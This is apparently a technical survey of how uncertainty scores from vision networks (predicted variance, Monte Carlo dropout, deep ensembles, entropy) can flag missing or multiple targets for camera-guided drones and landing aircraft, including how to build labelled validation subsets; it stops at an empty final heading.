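# Using a vision model's uncertainty to detect scenes that threaten its mission

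## Missing and multiple targets as hazards for a camera-guided system

Drones, aircraft and cars can steer using information that a neural network extracts from camera images. Many of their tasks depend on a single object in the scene, the target. For example, a racing drone has to find the next gate, and a landing aircraft has to find the runway. The task can fail when the target is missing from the image or when several objects in the image could each be the target. One possible warning sign is the network's uncertainty, a number that the software computes with each output and that should rise when the output is less reliable.

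### One gate, no gate, two gates

*Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2023) studies a simulated drone that flies round a circular track of eight gates. The drone has one forward-facing camera and no information about where the gates are. In its chain of neural networks, a perception model compresses each 64-by-64-pixel colour image into ten numbers, and a controller turns those numbers into four velocity commands: forward, sideways, up or down, and rate of turn.

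Bonatti, Madaan and colleagues (2019) introduced this design in *Learning Visuomotor Policies for Aerial Navigation Using Cross-Modal Representations*. They trained the perception model so that its ten numbers could be used both to reconstruct the image and to recover the distance, direction and orientation of the next visible gate. A conventional planning program with the full layout of the course flew the drone round the track, and the controller learned by imitation to reproduce the program's velocities from the camera images alone. The controller therefore outputs one set of velocities for every image, with no separate output to indicate that the image contains no gate or two gates.

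This works as intended when one gate is in view. The ten numbers encode the gate's position, and the velocities take the drone towards it.

When no gate is in view, the perception model has nothing to locate, but the controller still issues velocity commands. In the experiment by Arnez and colleagues, these commands followed a bias in the training flights: the drone would turn clockwise and move to the right. On a regular circular track, this may by chance bring the next gate into the frame. If the gate is elsewhere, the drone flies off course, and its commands have the same form as those issued with a good view.

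When two gates are in view, the predictions can split into two groups. Arnez and colleagues ran many varied copies of the networks on such an image, and the predicted sideways velocities formed two peaks, a pattern called a multimodal prediction. But the drone flew at the average of the predicted velocities. If half of the predictions are 1 metre per second to the left and half are 1 metre per second to the right, the average is zero and the drone flies straight ahead between the gates, a path that matches none of the predictions. Choosing one peak avoids this, but the drone may go through the wrong gate on a course with a fixed order.

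A mission hazard is a scene that can make the system fail its task, whether or not the model's output on it is wrong. For a drone that flies through gates, views with no gate or several gates are examples, and they are not unusual. Once the drone has passed a gate, the next one may lie outside the frame, and Arnez and colleagues note that random shifts in the gates' positions produce views with no gate, part of a gate or several gates. Bonatti and colleagues criticised an earlier guidance method because it needed the gate in view at all times.

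### From image to command to alarm

Self-driving cars use a longer chain of the same kind. In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, McAllister, Gal and colleagues (2017) describe software in which one component detects objects, another predicts how they will move, and a third turns the predictions into motor commands. An error early in the chain passes to every later component. In the crash they use as an example, a car's perception component confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky, and the error carried into motion planning. It was the first fatal crash involving an assisted driving system. They propose that each component pass on the uncertainty of its output along with the output itself, so that later components can allow for it.

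An alarm is a simpler use of the same information. The software computes an uncertainty score u(x) for each image x and compares it with a fixed threshold τ. If u(x) is greater than τ, it raises a flag. This can go wrong in two ways:

- A false alarm is a flag on a scene that posed no hazard. The drone stops in front of a gate that it could have flown through, or the aircraft abandons a good approach.
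- A missed hazard is a hazardous scene that raises no flag. The controller goes on issuing commands as if the view were a good one.

A threshold τ can avoid both false alarms and missed hazards only if every hazardous scene scores higher than every harmless one. When the scores overlap, lowering τ reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms. Arnez and colleagues saw such overlap between their gate views, so they warned of both errors.

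### Uncertainty from the model and from the image

Researchers divide uncertainty by its source, and the distinction matters for an alarm. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more training data could reduce it. The view without a gate is an example. Arnez and colleagues trained their perception model on 300,000 images with a visible gate, so its training did not determine what the ten numbers should be for an empty scene. Adding suitably labeled images without a gate would have fixed this.

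Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and more training data of the same kind would not remove it. For example, if an image contains two gates and does not show which comes next, a network can at best learn that the commands for both gates are plausible, however many similar images it trains on. Choosing between them would require information from outside the image, such as a map of the course or a record of the gates the drone has already passed.

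The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate than these examples suggest. Training on images without gates could teach a network to recognise an empty view, but no number of such images would show where the missing gate is. Views with two gates are ambiguous, and they may also be scarce in the training data, which would add epistemic uncertainty. A score that measures only one kind of uncertainty can therefore stay low on a scene where most of the uncertainty is of the other kind.

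### Four ways for a scene to be bad

People can easily overestimate what an uncertainty alarm detects because they often confuse four different properties of a scene.

| Property | What makes it true | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the operational design domain | The scene breaches a stated operating condition | A new specification |
| Out-of-distribution | The image is unlike the training data | New training data |
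| Wrongly processed | The model's output on the image is wrong | A new model |
| Hazardous to the mission | The scene can make the system fail its task | A change to any part of the system, such as a map, another sensor or a lower speed |

The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as clear daylight or a range of distances. An input can meet all of these conditions and still be unfamiliar to the model. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. If the operator's specification permits night flights, the night images are out-of-distribution but inside the domain. They add that the field has no generally agreed definition of "out-of-distribution", which makes the second row of the table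 the hardest to apply.

A vision model can process an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one wrongly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show this with an image classifier in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct, D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) is the true answer. They brightened test photographs in steps, and at the strongest setting the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 37.9%. Yet it still labelled a heavily brightened cat as a cat, and it mislabelled an unaltered photograph of a frog from the same source as its training data. A monitor that rejects only unfamiliar images would have rejected the correct label for the cat and accepted the wrong one for the frog.

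Guérin and colleagues define *model scope* by whether the model's answer is right. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) later uses the term differently, counting an input as in scope only if the network's internal representation contains the features its output stage relies on. An image can look valid and yield a number with high confidence even when the representation lacks those features.

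A wrong output is not always dangerous. Sinha and colleagues point out that the delivery drone's object detector is less likely to cause a collision by missing an unfamiliar bird far away than by missing a nearby tree. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) cites work on an autonomous car in which an obstacle detector's errors were threats only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles.

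The gate views show the reverse case, where a scene is hazardous even though the perception model makes no error. The model could encode both gates accurately, or represent an empty scene as empty, and the drone would still not have exactly one gate to fly to. Such scenes can also resemble the training data. Arnez and colleagues took their test images of these views from held-out parts of the data they had gathered for training, which by the usual convention makes them in-distribution. The controller's training flights included moments with no gate ahead, but the perception model's training images did not, so a view can be in-distribution for only one of the two components.

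Ferreira and colleagues observe that most work on monitoring aims to detect when a model is wrong. Good results at detecting such errors are encouraging, but they do not directly measure how many mission hazards a monitor would catch.

Whether a view is a mission hazard also depends on the rest of the system. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-camera racing drone that beat human champions in Abu Dhabi in 2025. Unlike the drone of Arnez and colleagues, it carries a map of the gates. It works out its position by matching gate corners in the image to the map, then combines the result with measurements of its acceleration and rotation. A second gate in view helps this drone, because the position calculation needs at least four corner points and a distant gate may supply the missing ones. In the fastest successful flight, 963 of 1,620 frames contained enough corners,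 and 263 of those frames used corners from two gates. The added corners reduced errors in position and orientation.

The map and motion sensors also let the drone keep flying through short gaps in its vision. On one flight, electrical interference corrupted 75% of the images, and the drone flew more than 25 metres without a valid one, passing through one gate before crashing into the next. Although the cause was a hardware fault, an empty scene would also have left the drone without a gate to correct its position estimate. An alarm that scores each image separately cannot distinguish a single frame without a target, which posed little danger to this system, from a long run of them, which ended the flight.

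### Target count as an operating condition

Designers can also write the number of targets into the specification. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, did so for a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their operational design domain has four conditions:

- The runway has distinctive markings.
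- There is only one runway whose approach cone contains the aircraft.
- The runway is fully visible in the image.
- The aircraft lands in clear daylight, without fog, rain or other bad weather.

The approach cone is a set of limits on the aircraft's position and attitude relative to a runway. It spans distances from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles, descent paths between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, and up to 4 degrees to either side, with further limits on roll, pitch and yaw. Four degrees is about 390 metres on each side at the far end and 10 metres at the near end. The aircraft can therefore be inside the cones of two parallel runways early in the approach, but this ambiguity disappears as it nears one of them.

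The visibility condition excludes missing targets. The cone condition excludes some ambiguous targets, but it restricts only the aircraft's position, not the contents of the image. A second runway can be visible without violating this condition, as long as the aircraft is outside that runway's cone. An image with two visible runways may therefore be inside the domain and still confuse the network.

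Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 synthetic training images in a public landing dataset, about 64%, were inside the domain. They checked only the cone, because the dataset does not record weather or lighting. They removed the images outside the domain before training. If they had kept them, more than a third of the training data would have been familiar to the network but outside its operating conditions.

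An aircraft can check the cone without using its camera. Dario and colleagues assumed that satellite navigation or a similar sensor would supply the aircraft's position and inertial sensors its attitude. They tested this check alongside monitors of the image and of the network, all of which rejected some images that the network had handled correctly.

The drone used by Arnez and colleagues has no list of gate positions, so it cannot check an equivalent rule. A separate detector could count the gates in each image, but it would be another network that can make errors. The uncertainty of the networks already on board is attractive because it requires neither a map nor a separate detector. Arnez and colleagues asked whether it could "help detect challenging scenes that can threaten the system mission". To do this, uncertainty must rise when a scene contains no target or several, and it must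 do so reliably enough for a drone or an aircraft to act on the warning.

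## Computing an uncertainty score from the model

A standard control network outputs one number for each command, such as a sideways velocity of 0.4 metres per second, but no measure of how reliable that number is. Researchers add an uncertainty score by training the network to predict the size of its own errors, by running it several times with random changes, or by comparing separately trained networks. The drone system of Arnez and colleagues combines all three methods.

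### Predicting a variance

The cheapest method adds a second output. For an image x, the network outputs a mean μ(x), which serves as the command, and a variance σ²(x), which describes how far the correct command is likely to lie from that mean. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train such a network by treating the correct command y as a draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the predicted mean and variance. Apart from a constant, the loss for one training example is

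L = (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + ½ log σ²(x)

The first term penalises errors, but less so when the predicted variance is large. The second term penalises large variances, which stops the network from predicting a high variance everywhere. For a given error, the loss is lowest when σ²(x) equals the squared error. So if the network is typically wrong by 0.5 metres per second on a certain kind of view, it learns to predict a variance of about 0.25 for such views.

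The training data therefore need only the correct commands, with no labels for uncertainty, as Kendall and Gal (2017) point out in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* Their network outputs the logarithm of the variance, which keeps the variance positive and avoids division by zero. Arnez Yagualca (2025), in *Quantifying and Using Uncertainty in Deep Learning-based UAV Navigation*, gives the same loss for the drone's control networks, which predict a mean and a variance for each of the four velocities.

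The predicted variance reflects scatter in the training examples, so it measures aleatoric uncertainty. It does not necessarily rise on unfamiliar images. Kendall and Gal trained a network to estimate depth on one set of photographs, then tested it on an unrelated set of indoor scenes. The average predicted variance fell slightly, from 0.485 to 0.461. An alarm that used only this output might not go off when the view contains no gate, if the network had never trained on such views.

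The loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so examples with a high predicted variance have less influence on training. Kendall and Gal present this as an advantage when some labels are wrong. But the network can also fit a rare, difficult view badly and predict a high variance for it, so that the error is treated as noise even if further training would have reduced that error.

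### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units in a network at each step so that the network does not fit its training data too closely. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on during use:

1. Run the same image through the network T times, with a different random set of units switched off each time.
2. Use the average of the T outputs as the prediction.
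3. Use the variance of the T outputs as the model's uncertainty.

Gal and Ghahramani justified this as an approximation to Bayesian inference. A Bayesian method considers every set of network weights that is plausible given the training data, rather than just one, and each dropout run represents one such set. The network needs no retraining if it was already trained with dropout. Gal and Ghahramani added a constant to the variance to account for noise in the data, and Kendall and Gal replaced that constant with the predicted variance described above.

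The evidence that this score rises on unfamiliar inputs is mixed. In Kendall and Gal's depth experiment, the dropout variance rose from 2.78 on familiar scenes to 4.87 on unfamiliar indoor ones. It was also higher with less training data, as epistemic uncertainty should be. When they trained on a quarter of the images, it was 7.73 on familiar scenes and 15.0 on the indoor ones.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, got a different result on simpler problems. They fitted a curve to 15, 50 or 150 training points, leaving a gap in the middle of the range. Two established Bayesian methods became more uncertain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout variance stayed about the same everywhere. In a second test, they withheld the centre of a two-dimensional pattern, and the dropout network made large errors there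 with no increase in variance.

Djupskås and colleagues tested only small networks with one dropout rate, and they say that rejecting the method fully would take more experiments. Still, a view without a gate resembles the gap in their training data, because the drone's perception model never trained on such a view. A designer would have to test whether dropout variance rises on these views. One possible reason for poor estimates, according to *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), is that the runs differ because each discards part of what the network has learned.

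### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same task. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues start each network from different random weights and show it the training examples in a different random order. They recommend five networks by default. Each network trains on the full dataset because training on random resamples, which each contain only about 63% of the distinct examples, gave worse results.

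The networks tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere. Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained from different random starts. These networks differed most in the gap, where data were scarce, so the combined uncertainty grew there, as it had for the Bayesian methods.

The disagreement between several networks, each with a single output, can serve as an uncertainty score. On a test problem with 20 training points, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this worked less well than an ensemble whose members also predicted a variance. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call deep ensembles the gold standard for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, but place them among the most computationally demanding methods.

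### Splitting the total variance

Suppose that M networks each predict a mean μₘ(x) and a variance σₘ²(x), and that all count equally. If μ̄(x) is the average of the means, the total variance is

V(x) = (1/M) Σ σₘ²(x) + (1/M) Σ (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))²

The first part is the average predicted variance, and the second is the variance of the predicted means. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) treats the first part as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. If the data determined the weights exactly, all the networks would be identical and the second part would be zero. The same formula applies to T dropout runs.

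Gillis and Trappenberg stress that such a split is a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the type of model and its inputs. For example, the choice between two gates would no longer count as noise if the network also received a record of earlier gates. Kendall and Gal found that either kind of uncertainty, when modelled alone, ranked pixels much as the other did. They suggest that each partly compensates when the other is not modelled.

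The two parts can also differ greatly in scale. *CLEAR* (2025) discusses an earlier experiment in which an ensemble's disagreement rose and fell in the right places but was far too small, while the predicted variance was almost the right size. A threshold on the total can therefore miss a large rise in disagreement. If the average predicted variance is 0.25 and the disagreement rises tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, the total increases by less than 4%. Separate thresholds for the two parts would avoid this.

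### Passing uncertainty from perception to control

The drone has two networks in a chain, so uncertainty about the encoding (the ten numbers from the perception model) should affect the uncertainty of the command. Arnez and colleagues express this as an integral, where z is the encoding, w the weights of a control network, D_p the perception training data and D_c the control training data:

p(y | x, D_c, D_p) = ∬ π(y | z, w) p(w | D_c) q(z | x, D_p) dw dz

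Here q(z | x, D_p) is the distribution of plausible encodings of the image, p(w | D_c) is the distribution of plausible control networks, and π(y | z, w) is the distribution of commands that one control network predicts from one encoding. The integral averages those commands over all plausible encodings and networks. It has no practical exact solution, so Arnez and colleagues approximate it by sampling:

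1. They run the perception model 32 times on the image with dropout on, which gives 32 encodings.
2. They feed every encoding to each of five control networks, which gives 160 pairs of a mean and a variance for each velocity.
3. They combine the 160 Gaussians with equal weight.

With N(y; μ, σ²) for a Gaussian density, the result is

p(y | x) ≈ (1/160) Σₘ Σₙ N(y; μₙ(zₘ), σₙ²(zₘ))

where m runs over the 32 encodings and n over the five control networks. The variance formula above then applies to all 160 predictions.

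The variance of the 160 means splits further into two parts. The first is the variance between the five control networks after averaging each network's means over the encodings, and it shows how much the networks disagree. The second is the variance across encodings within a network, averaged over the five networks, and it shows how much the uncertain encoding changes the command. A designer could use this split to find which component needs more data.

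In *Towards Safety Assured End-to-End Vision-Based Control for Autonomous Racing*, Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2023) use uncertainty to limit a racing car's commands directly, without an alarm. From a camera image, their network estimates the car's distance from the centre of the lane, its heading and the curvature of the track. They run the network several times with dropout and put each estimate into the equations of a safety rule that keeps the car in its lane. They then fit a Gaussian to the results and allow only steering and acceleration commands that satisfy the rule with a chosen probability. The car has fewer permitted commands when the estimates are more uncertain. But a single Gaussian would merge two distinct possibilities, such as two gates, into one broad estimate.

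### A calculation with two gates

Suppose a drone sees one gate to its left and one to its right. A sideways velocity of +1 metre per second takes it to one gate, and −1 takes it to the other. Half of the networks predict +1 and half predict −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 (a variance of 0.01).

The average command is 0. The average predicted variance is 0.01, and the variance of the means is 1, because every mean is 1 away from the average. The total variance is 1.01, about a hundred times that of a view in which all the networks agree on one gate, so any threshold between 0.01 and 1.01 would flag this view. Nearly all the variance comes from the variance of the means, which Depeweg and colleagues interpret as epistemic, even though more images of the same kind would not show which gate comes next.

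This split is likely when views with two gates are rare in training and the networks generalize to them differently. If such views are common and the training flights took each gate half of the time, the loss pushes every network towards the single Gaussian that best fits those examples, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.01. The networks then agree. The total variance is still 1.01, but all of it now counts as aleatoric, so an alarm based only on disagreement would miss the scene.

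Finally, suppose every network predicts +1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The total variance is 0.01, the same as for a clear view of one gate, so the alarm cannot flag the scene. This could happen if the training flights nearly always turned the same way. The command may still be correct, but we cannot tell from the score.

The networks in a small ensemble could also all choose the same gate by chance. If each of five networks were equally likely to choose either gate, independently of the others, all five would agree on 1 image in 16, and disagreement would miss those scenes even under these favourable conditions. The total variance is 0.97 when the networks split three to two and 0.65 when they split four to one, so a threshold just below 1.01 would miss those scenes as well.

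### Variance, entropy, mutual information and peaks

An alarm could compare quantities other than variance with a threshold. One is entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is, regardless of the distance between its parts. In a second decomposition, Depeweg and colleagues take the entropy of the combined prediction as the total uncertainty and the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions as the aleatoric part. They treat the difference, which is the mutual information between the command and the weights, as the epistemic part. It is zero when all the networks predict the same distribution.

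The table applies each measure to the two-gate scene and adds a case in which every network predicts both peaks, which a network with a single Gaussian output cannot do. Entropy and mutual information are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative.

| What the networks predict | Average predicted variance | Variance of means | Total variance | Entropy | Mutual information | Peaks |
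|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half +1, half −1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | −0.19 | 0.69 | 2 |
| All the same broad Gaussian | 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.42 | 0 | 1 |
| All both peaks | 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 | −0.19 | 0 | 2 |
| All +1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.88 | 0 | 1 |

Total variance is high in the first three cases, which makes it the safest single score to use here. It also depends on how much the two commands differ, so if they were +0.2 and −0.2, it would be only 0.05. A low score is reasonable when the two gates are almost in line and the drone can choose between them later, but the score may then rise only when the drone is close to them.

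Entropy is less useful for this scene. The two-peaked prediction has an entropy of −0.19, the same as a single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2. An entropy threshold low enough to flag the two gates would also flag one-gate views with slightly noisy commands. Variance corresponds to scoring predictions by squared error, and entropy to scoring them by the logarithm of the probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) derives both kinds of measure from a single framework.

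Mutual information detects only the first case. Once the peaks are well separated, moving them further apart does not increase it, and for five equally weighted networks it cannot exceed the natural logarithm of five, about 1.61. *Quantifying and Using System Uncertainty in UAV Navigation* (Arnez, Radermacher and Espinoza, 2022) uses a version of it for another purpose, to choose which control network the drone should follow.

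The number of peaks describes the ambiguity most directly, but it fails as a measure of uncertainty when the networks predict one broad Gaussian. Two equally weighted Gaussians with the same standard deviation form two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. The number of peaks found in a set of samples also depends on how much the software smooths them. Gal and Ghahramani expected dropout predictions to have many peaks and warned that a mean and a variance give only limited information about those predictions.

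A network can learn both peaks if its output is flexible enough. Depeweg and colleagues gave their network an extra random input, so that one set of weights could produce different outputs for the same x. They trained it on 750 points in which y followed 10 sin(x) or 10 cos(x) with equal probability, plus noise. The network learned both branches. The aleatoric part of its uncertainty was smallest near where the branches cross, and the epistemic part grew where training points were scarce. The decomposition can therefore put this kind of ambiguity in the aleatoric part if the model can represent two answers.

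### Reading the score at the perception or control output

An alarm can use the spread of either the 32 encodings or the 160 commands. The encodings are available first and do not require the control networks. Arnez and colleagues observed that the spread of the encodings differed between views with no gate, one gate and two gates, and considered it suitable for detecting anomalies early.

However, the encoding has no physical unit, and some of it has little to do with the gate. Arnez Yagualca explains that training used the first four of the ten numbers to predict the gate's distance, direction and orientation, while the other six only helped to reconstruct the image. A strange background could therefore raise the perception score even when the gate's position is clear.

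The control output filters out variation that does not affect the command. Suppose a control network's sideways velocity command changes by 0.5 for each unit of the first number and does not depend on the seventh. A standard deviation of 2 in the first number adds a variance of (0.5 × 2)² = 1 to the command, while the same spread in the seventh adds nothing. The command's standard deviation is in metres per second, which makes it easier to relate a threshold to a safe flight path.

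This filtering can also hide a hazard. If very different encodings of an empty view all lead to the same habitual turn, the control score stays low while the perception score is high. The reverse can happen with two gates, when the perception model encodes both consistently and the ambiguity appears only as the control networks choose between them. Using both scores would cover both situations, but each extra threshold could add false alarms. In this system, the control score also depends partly on extrapolation, because Arnez and colleagues did not train the control networks on encodings with the spread that dropout produces.

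### Computing cost and single-pass methods

Predicting a variance adds almost no computation, but repeated runs can be slow. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds to process a 640-by-480-pixel image on an NVIDIA Titan X graphics processor. Fifty dropout runs often made such a network about 50 times slower, which would mean 7.5 seconds per image. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover 75 metres in that time. Current hardware is faster, but the extra runs still multiply the amount of computation.

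Gal and Ghahramani answered that the runs can happen at the same time, so the delay need not grow. Kendall and Gal found this difficult because of limited memory on the graphics processor. The amount of computation also depends on where the dropout is, because layers before the first dropout layer need to run only once per image. A network with dropout only near its end therefore takes much less computation to sample. The drone system also saves computation by sharing one perception model among five small control networks. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (2025) describes a related compromise called sub-ensembles, which use parts of a single model to produce varied predictions.

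These savings may not be enough for small aircraft. In *Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection*, Blei, Jourdan and Gählert (2022), of the drone company Wingcopter, studied cameras that detect other air traffic. They argue that repeated runs increase computing time by orders of magnitude, which rules out real-time detection with high-resolution cameras on the low-power hardware drones usually carry.

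Their alternative changes only the training. They add a loss term that penalises the detector unless the average entropy of its class probabilities is higher on unfamiliar objects than on known ones by a set margin. They supplied the unfamiliar objects by adding computer-generated aircraft to real images. On generated objects not used in training, their measure of how well the detector separated unfamiliar objects from known objects and background rose by 129%, and running time did not increase. But the entropy score applies only to individual detections. If the image contains no target, there may be no detection to score, and two runways that are both easy to recognise would each receive a low entropy.

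Other single-pass methods score the network's internal activations instead. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations* (Postels, Blum and colleagues, 2020) fits a probability distribution to one layer's activations z over the training data. The epistemic score for a new image is −log p(z), which is high when its activations are rare under that distribution. If the distribution is a single Gaussian, the score is a constant plus half the squared distance between z and the mean, measured relative to the spread of the training activations. Scores from deeper layers behaved much like those of deep ensembles.

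The main weakness is feature collapse. A network learns to ignore details that do not matter for its task, so an unfamiliar image can produce the same activations as a familiar one. Postels and colleagues reduced this by also training the network to reconstruct its input, which improved detection of out-of-distribution inputs but made the score harder to interpret close to the training data. The drone's perception model already learns to reconstruct images, so it may have less feature collapse, but this would need testing on views without a gate.

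Gillis and Trappenberg rate several single-pass methods that measure distance from the training data as top-tier for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Their survey centres on classification, however, and steering commands are a regression problem. Three papers from 2026 are closer to robot control:

- *ELLIPSE* (2026) predicts waypoints for a robot and uses evidential learning, in which one run gives the prediction and both kinds of uncertainty. It calls the delay of dropout and ensembles prohibitive for real-time robotics.
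- *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) adds an uncertainty estimate to a robot control model that is already trained. The preparation takes one pass over the supporting data and one matrix factorisation, and there is no second model to train or run.
- *UfM* (2026) estimates uncertainty in depth from a single camera. It runs the network once per image and measures disagreement between successive views of the same scene.

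These methods largely resolve the objection about speed, but whether they detect mission hazards depends on what they measure. If views with two gates were rare in training, a score for unfamiliar activations could flag one even when every network in an ensemble would have chosen the same gate. If such views were common and the training flights sometimes took one gate and sometimes the other, that score would stay low, but a predicted variance from the same run would be high. The combination still fails if such views were common and the training flights always followed one rule, such as taking the nearer gate. The drone would then follow that rule with low uncertainty, even on a course where the farther gate comes next.

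## Building validation subsets for missing and multiple targets

To test whether a score rises on hazardous scenes, designers need images with a known number of targets. They can take held-out images, which the networks did not train on, and sort them into validation subsets that each share one condition, such as "no gate visible". The sorting needs care because mistakes can make an uninformative score look reliable.

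### The three gate subsets

Arnez and colleagues made three subsets of 200 images each: one with exactly one visible gate, one with no gate in front of the drone, and one with several gates. They took the images from the validation data of both networks. Of the 300,000 perception images, 80% were for training and 20% for validation and testing. Of the 17,000 control images, 90% were for training, which left about 1,700.

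Every perception image shows a gate, so the empty views must have come from those 1,700 control images. Bonatti and colleagues generated each perception image by choosing a random distance to the gate, drone orientation and gate angle, and an empty image would have had no gate to label.

A high score on this subset could therefore be due to the missing gate or to the image being out-of-distribution for the perception model. If a designer later adds empty views to the training data, the score may fall even though the gate is still missing.

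The source of the images could also distort the comparison. The perception images show gates from random positions, while the control images show views along a planned flight path. If most of the one-gate images came from the perception set, their scores could differ from those of the empty views partly because of the change of source. Taking all three subsets from the same flights would avoid this.

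A fourth subset could test the effect of unfamiliarity, using images of one clear gate against a new background. If these images score as high as the empty views, the alarm is probably detecting unfamiliar images rather than the absence of a gate.

### From camera position to label

A designer can build such subsets in six steps:

1. Record the position and orientation of the camera and of every target for each image.
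2. Compute which targets fall inside the image.
3. Apply fixed rules to targets that are partly visible, hidden or very distant.
4. Assign the image to a subset according to the number of targets.
5. Check the result by hand.
6. Set aside a separate test set for the final count of errors.

The second step is a short calculation. Let P be the position of one corner of a gate, C the position of the camera, and R the rotation from world axes to camera axes. The corner's coordinates relative to the camera are (X, Y, Z) = R(P − C), with X to the right, Y down and Z forward. In an image w pixels wide and h pixels high, the corner appears at

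u = w/2 + fX/Z,  v = h/2 + fY/Z

where f = w / (2 tan(θ/2)) and θ is the horizontal field of view. The corner is in the image if Z > 0, 0 ≤ u < w and 0 ≤ v < h. A fisheye lens needs a different formula.

A simulator supplies the positions exactly, and in a laboratory, motion-capture cameras can measure them. In *Continual Learning for Robust Gate Detection under Dynamic Lighting*, Qiao, Ramasamy and colleagues (2024) used 16 such cameras to locate a real drone and four gates to within a millimetre. From these measurements they computed the centre, distance and orientation of each visible gate in 6,760 images.

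The labels suit training a gate detector, but they could give the wrong number of gates in an image. They divide each image into 12 cells, and each cell can hold one gate centre. If half of a gate is in view but its centre is just outside the image, the gate gets no label. Two distant gates with centres in the same cell share one entry.

Labelling corners avoids these problems but introduces others. *Race Against the Machine* (Bosello, Aguiari and colleagues, 2023) labels the inner corners of racing gates and records whether each corner is inside the image. The labels do not distinguish a visible corner from one hidden behind an obstacle, so a mostly hidden gate can have the same labels as a fully visible one. A gate is left unlabelled if none of its corners is visible. If a camera with a 90-degree field of view points at the centre of a 1.5-metre opening, all four inner corners leave the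 image at a distance of about 0.75 metres. An image without a labelled gate may therefore come from a drone that is about to fly safely through one.

The rule for counting a gate as visible also has to account for distance. A gate's width in pixels is f times its real width divided by its distance, where f is the focal length in pixels. In an image 64 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, f is 32, so a 1.5-metre gate is about 5 pixels wide at 10 metres and less than 2 pixels wide at 30 metres. A designer might count a gate as visible if all its inner corners are in plain view and it is at least 4 pixels wide, and as absent only if no part of it is in the image. All other cases would go into a separate subset of partial and distant gates, because mixing clear and doubtful cases would make the results hard to interpret.

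In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) used 1,024-pixel images so that a runway would still be recognisable 6,000 metres away. With their 60-degree field of view, a runway 45 metres wide is about 7 pixels wide at that distance. The public database they started with usually misplaced runway corners by a few metres, which they considered enough to spoil a label, so they corrected the coordinates separately for each source of images. They placed a virtual camera above each end of a runway, used a detector to find the painted stripes, and calculated the corner positions from the result.

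"Several runways" can mean several in the image or several on which the aircraft could land from its current position. Bougacha and colleagues record both by considering every runway that could appear in the image and checking whether the aircraft is inside that runway's approach cone. The earlier paper *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) limits its system to one runway on which the aircraft could land, because an object detector alone can hardly choose between parallel runways. A system with a map may cope with a second runway in the distance but not with two parallel runways straight ahead, so these cases belong in separate subsets.

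Some positions are too close to a boundary for a firm label. Small differences in runway coordinates can put the same aircraft position inside the cone in one image source and outside it in another. For such cases, Bougacha and colleagues added a band around the cone called the Extended ODD (operational design domain).

Manual checks catch errors that geometric calculations cannot detect. Bougacha and colleagues planned about 150,000 images and kept about 110,000, rejecting images in which the camera was inside a hillside or the runway markings were missing. Bosello and colleagues used a detector to label their images, corrected the labels, retrained the detector, and finally reviewed every label themselves.

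People are less reliable at placing exact boundaries. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) warns that hand labels from fast flights are imprecise because of motion blur and rolling shutter, the distortion caused by recording an image row by row. It is safer to calculate the number of gates and have people find hidden gates and faulty images.

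The separate test set guards against a threshold that fits the validation images too well. Suppose a designer sets the threshold just below the lowest score among 200 empty views. The alarm then flags all 200, but a new view of the same kind has a 1 in 201 chance of scoring lower than all of them. Trying many types of score and keeping the best makes the validation result even more optimistic.

### Moving gates to create hazardous views

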